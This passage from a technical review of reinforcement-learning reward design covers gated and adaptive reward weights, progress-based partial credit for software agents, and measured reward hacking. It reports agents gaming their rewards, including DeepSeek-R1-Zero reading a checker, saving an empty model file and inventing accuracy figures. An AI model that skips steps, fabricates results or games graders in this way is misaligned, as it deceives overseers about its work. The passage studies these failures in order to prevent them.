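| Mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 8.5 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| Citations, Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 | 43.7 |
| Citations, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 37.4 | 53.1 | 65.7 |
| Open-ended, Qwen3-4B | 57.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

Equal weights made the model worse in only one of the six rows. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, they nearly doubled accuracy, even though formatting and length scores rose to almost 98. This model started with lower accuracy than Qwen3-4B, so its accuracy had less room to fall. For open-ended requests, the components were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together, so the model had little opportunity to raise one at the expense of another. The same reward model provided the training rewards and the test scores for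 this task, so the small gains from AMRP there are weak evidence.

The training method also matters. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy in mathematics was 37.5 with GRPO but 54.3 with PPO, which does not standardize rewards within groups of answers. It was 52.5 with GDPO, which standardizes each component separately, much as MO-GRPO does. AMRP raised the PPO and GDPO figures to 57.8 and 57.2. With GRPO, AMRP also raised accuracy, but the formatting and length scores fell from about 94 with equal weights to about 70.

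A fixed preference for accuracy helped less. GRPO reached 45.9 with weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards. AMRP reached 60.2 with the same weights as a fixed preference, about the same as without them.

Adaptive weights have two weaknesses that these experiments do not test. First, GRPO's standardization can still cancel the weights. In a group with no correct answer, a short guess in the right format gets a large positive advantage, however small the weights on format and brevity are. AMRP may have avoided a collapse on Qwen3-4B partly because that model could already solve many problems.

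The second is that AMRP assumes a low-scoring component deserves more weight. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.068 on correctness and 0.007 on negative answers, so AMRP's formula would give negative answers more than three times the weight of correctness. The weights would shift back once negative answers became common, but by then the model might no longer produce enough correct answers to learn from. A designer could counter this with a lasting preference for correctness, but would first have to know which component to prefer.

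### A search agent with five components

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a fuller account of the run in which reward and accuracy parted at step 1,302. The agent was a language model that answered questions with the help of a search tool. Its reward had five components:

| Component | Effect on reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | From 0 to 1 | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer |
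| Grounding | Positive | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved text |
| Cost | Negative | Number of searches and turns |
| Redundancy | Negative | Similar or repeated searches |
| Invalid actions | Negative | Badly formed tool calls |

The agent could earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties without answering correctly. At step 500, its answers matched the reference exactly on about 26.8 per cent of test questions. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9 per cent, while the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88 per cent. The decline began well before step 1,302, when the answers became excessively long and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The agent made only about one search per question at step 1,000, which contradicts the book's explanation that it had learned to search a lot.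 An agent that searches once receives a small cost penalty and no redundancy penalty.

The repair multiplies the other four components by a gate that depends on correctness, c:

R = c + g(c) × (grounding − penalties), where g(c) = c/(1 + e⁻ᶜ)

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for c = 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct one. Verma prefers this to an all-or-nothing gate because it gives a partly correct answer some credit for being grounded. Like the brevity gate, this one fails if the agent almost never gets anything right. In that case, Verma recommends first training on examples or giving partial credit.

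This gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that answers wrongly loses no reward for repeated or badly formed searches. A fully correct answer still earns more reward than a wrong one unless the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than 1.37. Gating only the grounding reward would apply the penalties to every answer.

Some of Verma's comparison runs don't fit the simple explanation that summing the reward components causes the collapse. In one, the agent trained on the ungated sum didn't collapse, though it did worse than with the gated reward. In another, the reward was for correctness alone, and the agent made more and more searches until Verma stopped the run at around step 600. The extra components thus prevented runaway searching but allowed the collapse. A gate with a constant value did worst of all the changes to the reward's structure. The runs that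 removed single components were unfinished, and the account comes from one developer's project, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do.

No experiment has compared gating with adaptive weights directly:

| Remedy | Source | Compared with | Not compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating on a chosen anchor | Li and colleagues | Correctness only, fixed weights, minimum, constraints, MO-GRPO, Dr. GRPO | AMRP, GDPO |
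| Adaptive weights | Yuan and colleagues | Equal weights, one fixed preference for accuracy, two earlier adaptive rules | Gating, correctness only |
| Smooth gate on correctness | Verma | Ungated sum, correctness only, constant gate | AMRP, anchor selection |

The reported scores cannot answer the question either, because the two mathematics experiments both used a version of Qwen3-4B but had different problems and different limits on answer length (512 and 3,000 tokens). AMRP's experiments also did not include a run that rewarded accuracy alone, so it is unclear whether the formatting and length rewards helped or only did less harm under adaptive weights.

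### When a second reward helps

Adding a reward can also reduce hacking. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, a program that checks whether a picture contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt. With this reward alone, the generators often produced the right objects in simplified scenes with little or no background. When the researchers added a score from a model of human preferences, the pictures still contained the right objects, and the scenes were richer.

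The second reward delayed the hacking and made it less severe, but Liang and colleagues report that shortcuts could still dominate after enough training. They recommend stopping training early. Their evidence is mainly example pictures, and they give no measured rate of hacking.

In these experiments, the human preference score penalizes an exploit of the first reward, since people tend to dislike an empty background. A brevity bonus does not penalize wrong answers, and it gives the model another way to earn reward. Adding a component is therefore more likely to help if it gives a low score to the exploit it is meant to prevent.

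Some exploits satisfy every component of the reward, so gating one component on another would not exclude them. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a program that proposes new crystals. The reward combined stability, novelty and diversity. Without a rule against it, the program learned to arrange atoms of a single known element in new ways. These structures looked stable and matched no known structure, so they passed the benchmark's tests. They made up 53.5 per cent of the crystals that the benchmark counted as successes, but none was a new compound.

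Prakash and colleagues also had to adapt their repair to group-relative training. When too few known materials exist to judge a crystal's stability reliably, the method gives the crystal an advantage of zero and leaves it out of the group average. The researchers gave single-element structures the lowest reward instead. An advantage of zero is better than the negative advantage of an ordinary failure, so the program would have drifted towards proposing them. With the complete set of rules, 45.5 per cent of the program's proposals passed the benchmark, up from 13.4 per cent before training, and only 0.4 per cent of the successes contained a single element.

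## A software agent paid for progress in its workspace

An agent learns nothing from a gated reward if it always fails, and most attempts at long software tasks fail. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, generated 1,170 such tasks, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B, without further training, solved only 3.2 per cent of them in single attempts. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, which happens to 92 per cent of groups of eight when each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. Hu and colleagues therefore also reward the agent for partial progress, using a score that falls when the agent destroys its own work.

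### Tasks built from their answers

A progress score needs a reference to compare unfinished work with. In Sokoban, a search algorithm can count the remaining steps, but no such algorithm exists for a half-built database. Hu and colleagues instead start from the finished result. Their program generates a complete, correct dataset, writes it out as clean input files, and then damages those files according to a plan that it saves. The agent sees only the damaged files and the instructions. Because the program has the original data, it can work out what each of the agent's output files should contain at every stage.

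One task is to build a data warehouse, a database that a company uses for analysis. The agent receives six months of messy retail records, with duplicates and missing values. It has to produce two accurate report files and a clean database in which a central sales table is linked to tables that describe things such as customers and products. The agent works in a partly fixed order. It inspects the sources, reconciles the sales records and cleans the descriptive tables, loads the sales, computes and checks totals, and writes the reports. Smaller versions have 30 customers and 48 transactions a month, and large ones have 480 customers and 960 transactions a month.

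The task has nine checkpoints, such as whether the database is readable, whether the sales table is right and whether the totals are right. Some checkpoints have prerequisites. For example, the checkpoint for the links between tables requires both the sales table and the descriptive tables.

### Credit up to the weakest prerequisite

Each checkpoint v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. A grading program gives the checkpoint a partial score c_v between 0 and 1, for example according to how many records are correct and how many are missing. The credit c̃_v is the lowest partial score among the checkpoint itself and all its direct and indirect prerequisites. The progress score of a workspace s is then

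Φ(s) = Σ w_v c̃_v(s)

A simplified warehouse has three checkpoints. The product table has weight 0.2. The sales table has weight 0.3 and requires the product table. The monthly totals have weight 0.5 and require both tables. The middle columns show the credit for each checkpoint after each turn.

| Turn | Action | Products | Sales | Totals | Φ | Change in Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build the product table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
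| 2 | Write correct totals without a sales table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Get half of the sales table right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | Delete the product table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | Rebuild the product table | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 6 | Correct the rest of the sales table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.4 |

Deleting and rebuilding the product table changes the score by −0.6 and then +0.6, so the agent gains nothing by repeating this. The correct totals earn nothing at turn 2 because there is no sales table yet. They earn credit at turns 3 and 6, when the agent works on that table. Training also credits each turn for later changes in the score, so the agent can still learn that writing the totals was useful.

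Simpler forms of partial credit leave out the prerequisites. *T1* (2026), another method for training agents that work in a command line, rewards them for the number of checks their work passes. Under such a rule, the agent in the example would earn 0.5 for the totals even without a sales table. Hu and colleagues also object that these counts don't account for lost progress. But if the designer counts the passed checks only once, at the end of the run, the agent can't gain extra reward by undoing and redoing its work either.

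*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) treats progress in written reasoning as something that can only grow, because a model that takes a wrong turn in a proof can always go back to an earlier lemma. But a software agent that overwrites a file may be unable to restore it, so its progress can fall.

### What a run earns

After each turn, the agent receives 0.25 times the change in the progress score. The changes telescope, and the score of the untouched workspace is zero, so the total reward for a run that ends in state s_T is

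R = 1 + 0.25Φ(s_T) if the run passes, and 0.25Φ(s_T) otherwise

A run passes if the agent submits work that the verifier, a strict program, accepts. An agent that submits a perfect warehouse earns a reward of 1.25, but one that builds the same warehouse and runs out of space before submitting it earns 0.25.

Potential-based shaping requires a final potential of zero, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential because, without it, the shaping rewards would add up to zero in every run, and a group of eight failures would again have eight equal rewards.

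They measured the difference on 12 versions of the warehouse task, giving the untrained 27B model and the trained one eight attempts at each. None of the 192 attempts passed, even after training, so a reward only for passing would have given the model nothing to learn from. The progress score still distinguished among failures. It varied within all 24 groups, with final scores such as 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90. In one group from the trained model, two attempts submitted an incomplete warehouse, five ran out of space, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it.

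### Stopping at 0.9

Keeping the final term gives the agent something to lose. Suppose its workspace has a score of 0.9, and the only way to finish is a risky change that wrecks all the files if it fails. Stopping earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for certain. If the change succeeds with probability q, attempting it earns 1.25q on average. The agent should therefore attempt it only if

q > 0.225/1.25 = 0.18

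A designer who only wants finished warehouses would want the agent to make the attempt whenever it has any chance of success. But at a 15 per cent chance, the attempt earns 0.1875 on average, so the agent does better by leaving the task unfinished.

The threshold depends on how much work survives a failure. In general, if λ is the weight of the progress score and a failed attempt leaves a score of f, the attempt pays when

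q > λ(0.9 − f)/(1 + λ(1 − f))

| Weight λ | Failure leaves 0 | Failure leaves 0.5 | Failure leaves 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| 1 | 45% | 27% | 0% |

An agent with command-line access can often copy its files before a risky change and restore them afterwards, which puts it in the last column. It can't do this if the change uses up the space or time needed to restore them.

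Hu and colleagues derive a limit on this distortion. Suppose one policy passes with probability p₁ and another with a higher probability p₂. The reward can favour the first policy only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.2. The certain stop in the example has p₁ = 0 and a threshold of 0.18, slightly below this limit because the example stops at a score of 0.9, while the limit allows for a failed run with a score of 1. For a policy that already passes half the time, the limit falls to 0.1. If its failures all end at 0.9, it earns 0.7375 on average, more than the 0.6875 earned by a policy that passes 55 per cent of the time and wrecks its files otherwise.

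They point out that a failed run earns at most 0.25 and a successful run always earns 1.25, so no failed run can earn more than a successful one. The distortion affects only averages over runs with uncertain outcomes, but training optimizes those averages.

Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards in a group, as GRPO does, raises the threshold. Suppose four of eight attempts stop at 0.9 and four take the risk. If all four risky attempts fail, the safe ones get an advantage of 1 and the risky ones −1, however small λ is. Averaged over all possible outcomes, training favours the risk only if it succeeds more than about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent without the division. Hu and colleagues' training recipe subtracts the group's average but mentions no division, so this effect may not have occurred in their runs. They chose λ = 0.25 without trying other values.

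### Checks against false progress

A progress score helps only if the agent can't raise it without doing the work. Hu and colleagues admit a task to the collection only if it passes eight automatic checks. One check tries 14 known ways of gaming a grader, such as handing in empty files, copying the input or looking for the hidden answer, and each must receive zero from both the verifier and the progress score. Another requires the progress score to rise to 1 along a correct solution and to fall when the program damages finished work.

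The progress score, the verifier and two sample solutions must also have separate code, so that neither grader inherits a bug from the other. All these parts could still reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, because coding agents helped write them. Hu and colleagues reviewed each task specification themselves.

The 14 probes test strategies that somebody has already thought of, in an untouched workspace. One probe is a minimal file in the right format. It isn't clear how this probe fits with the warehouse runs that ended at 0.05, the level for a readable database with part of the right structure. Such a run earns only about 0.01, though, and the agent can't earn it twice.

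### Skipped and forged steps

The prerequisites matter because agents do skip early steps and fabricate the results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models multi-step jobs in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction, and logged every file they read or changed. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common kind, 31 per cent of all exploits, was skipping a required step or fabricating its result.

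In one task, an agent had to prepare data, train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it never opened the model file, then saved an empty file and invented plausible accuracy figures. With prerequisite credit, those figures would earn nothing if a checkpoint for the model gave the empty file zero. That checkpoint would have to inspect the model itself, because the original checker already required a file to exist and the empty file met that requirement.

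Thaman also joined steps into chains of up to seven, in which later steps need the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and moderately more common in chains of three or four. At five steps the average exploit rate jumped to 8.1 per cent, and then it levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks, since agents can check their own results in the first four steps, but the fifth is the first to be graded on data they cannot see.

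Harder versions of the tasks raised the rates further, although they offered the same opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. Successful honest solutions needed a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 in the standard versions, and designers most want to give partial credit on tasks like these.

Verifying each step reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 4.4 per cent. Adding stricter graders, randomised intermediate results and restricted file access lowered it to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate stayed at about 83 per cent. Thaman regards the measured exploit rates as lower bounds because new kinds of exploit may not show up in the logs.

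The exact figures may be unreliable. Thaman describes ten examples of each six-step family per model, or 60 scored steps, plus 35 chains across all families. Several reported rates for a single family are below 1 per cent, which would be less than one exploit in 60 steps. The large differences between models are more credible than the small ones. The benchmark tests finished models, so it shows what agents try in chained tasks but not whether a particular reward taught them to do it.

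### Training results

Hu and colleagues trained three open models on their tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that fully solved a task, before and after training. ALE-CM consists of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and the figures cover 22 tasks from version 3.0 and 18 from version 4.0.

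| Model | ALE-CM | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 → 7 | – | – | 17.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 → 16 | 9 → 14 | 4 → 10 | 76.4 → 79.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 20 → 27 | 29 → 37 | – |

All the changes are improvements, but most of the test sets are small. Hu and colleagues stress that the trained 27B model matches GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on ALE-CM with five attempts per task, meaning that each solved five of the 18 tasks at least once. On single attempts, the trained model succeeded 16 per cent of the time and the two larger systems 28 per cent.

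To find out what the progress score contributes, they also trained the 9B model on the same tasks while rewarding it only for passing. The next table gives the results on ALE-CM. The graded score comes from the benchmark's own graders and allows partial credit.

| Reward in training | Average graded score | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
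| No training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Passing only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Passing and current progress at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |
| Passing and change in progress | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |

Rewarding the agent only for passing produced no improvement. It also took 16.7 GPU-hours per training step, compared with 9.0 when the agent was rewarded for the change in progress, because the training program discards groups whose rewards are all equal and has to generate new ones.

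The progress reward's advantage is clearer in the graded score than in the number of finished tasks. With 18 tasks and five attempts at each, a single attempt accounts for the difference between 6 and 7 per cent, and a single task for that between 6 and 11 per cent. An agent that had learned to stop at a good unfinished state would also raise its graded score without finishing more tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that such behaviour would have lowered the pass rates, which did not fall. Counting how often agents stop with a high score and space left would test this more directly.

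The reward in the third row is based on the current score at every turn instead of the change in score, so it rewards an agent for staying in a nearly finished state. Hu and colleagues observed that runs under this reward were longer and more often ran out of space before submitting.

### When a model has to estimate progress

Most tasks don't come with a hidden answer, so the designer has to estimate progress. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use websites. Its method, MiRA, has the language model Gemini-2.5-pro write a list of subgoals for each task, such as clicking the button that copies a code repository, and later check which ones the agent has reached.

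They tested how well these lists predict success. In about 84 per cent of random pairs of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had completed the larger share of its subgoals. But 21 per cent of the runs that completed every subgoal still failed, and 40 per cent of the successful runs skipped at least one. An agent may miss a subgoal only because it found another route, so prerequisite credit based on such a list could penalize a valid solution.

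A second model then learns to predict progress at every step. Its training labels rise in a straight line between subgoals. If an agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, and the run ends successfully at step 9, the label is 0.5 at step 3 and 0.87 at step 7. The label therefore rises even on a step that achieves nothing. The model's input includes the agent's past actions as well as the current page, so it might learn to treat a long history as a sign of progress.

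With P(s) for the predicted progress, the agent's reward is

r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the reward for completing the task and α sets the weight. P always lies between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the changes therefore add up to at most α in a run. But an agent can collect nearly all of α by reaching a page that the model mistakes for the end of the task. An exact score prevents that error, while telescoping only limits what it is worth.

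Wang and colleagues describe the subgoals as auxiliary, since a separate model estimates the chance of final success from the true reward alone. But they train the agent on the reward with the progress term, and that term doesn't return to zero at the end. They acknowledge that their method gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. An imperfect progress score can evidently still help, since the method raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B to 43.0 per cent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. WebRL, an earlier method, reached 35.1 per cent with the same model.

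The danger is greatest when every attempt in a group fails, because only the progress score then distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yu Wang in which GRPO agents collapsed when the extra reward did not match the task. They consider their own method safe in groups where every attempt fails only because its score is exact.

A useful way to test a progress score is to count the runs that score high but still fail. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) did this for web agents and found far fewer such failures when a program computed progress from the website's stored data than when a language model judged it or the score relied on surface features. Partial credit alone offers little protection against reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), rewarding a coding model for each test passed, rather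 than only for passing all of them, delayed reward hacking slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even a score computed from the right data covers only what its checkpoints measure. The nine warehouse checkpoints cover the new database and its reports. If an agent deleted the original sales records after loading them, no checkpoint would detect the loss, and the agent would keep its full reward. A designer who anticipated this could add a tenth checkpoint for the original files.
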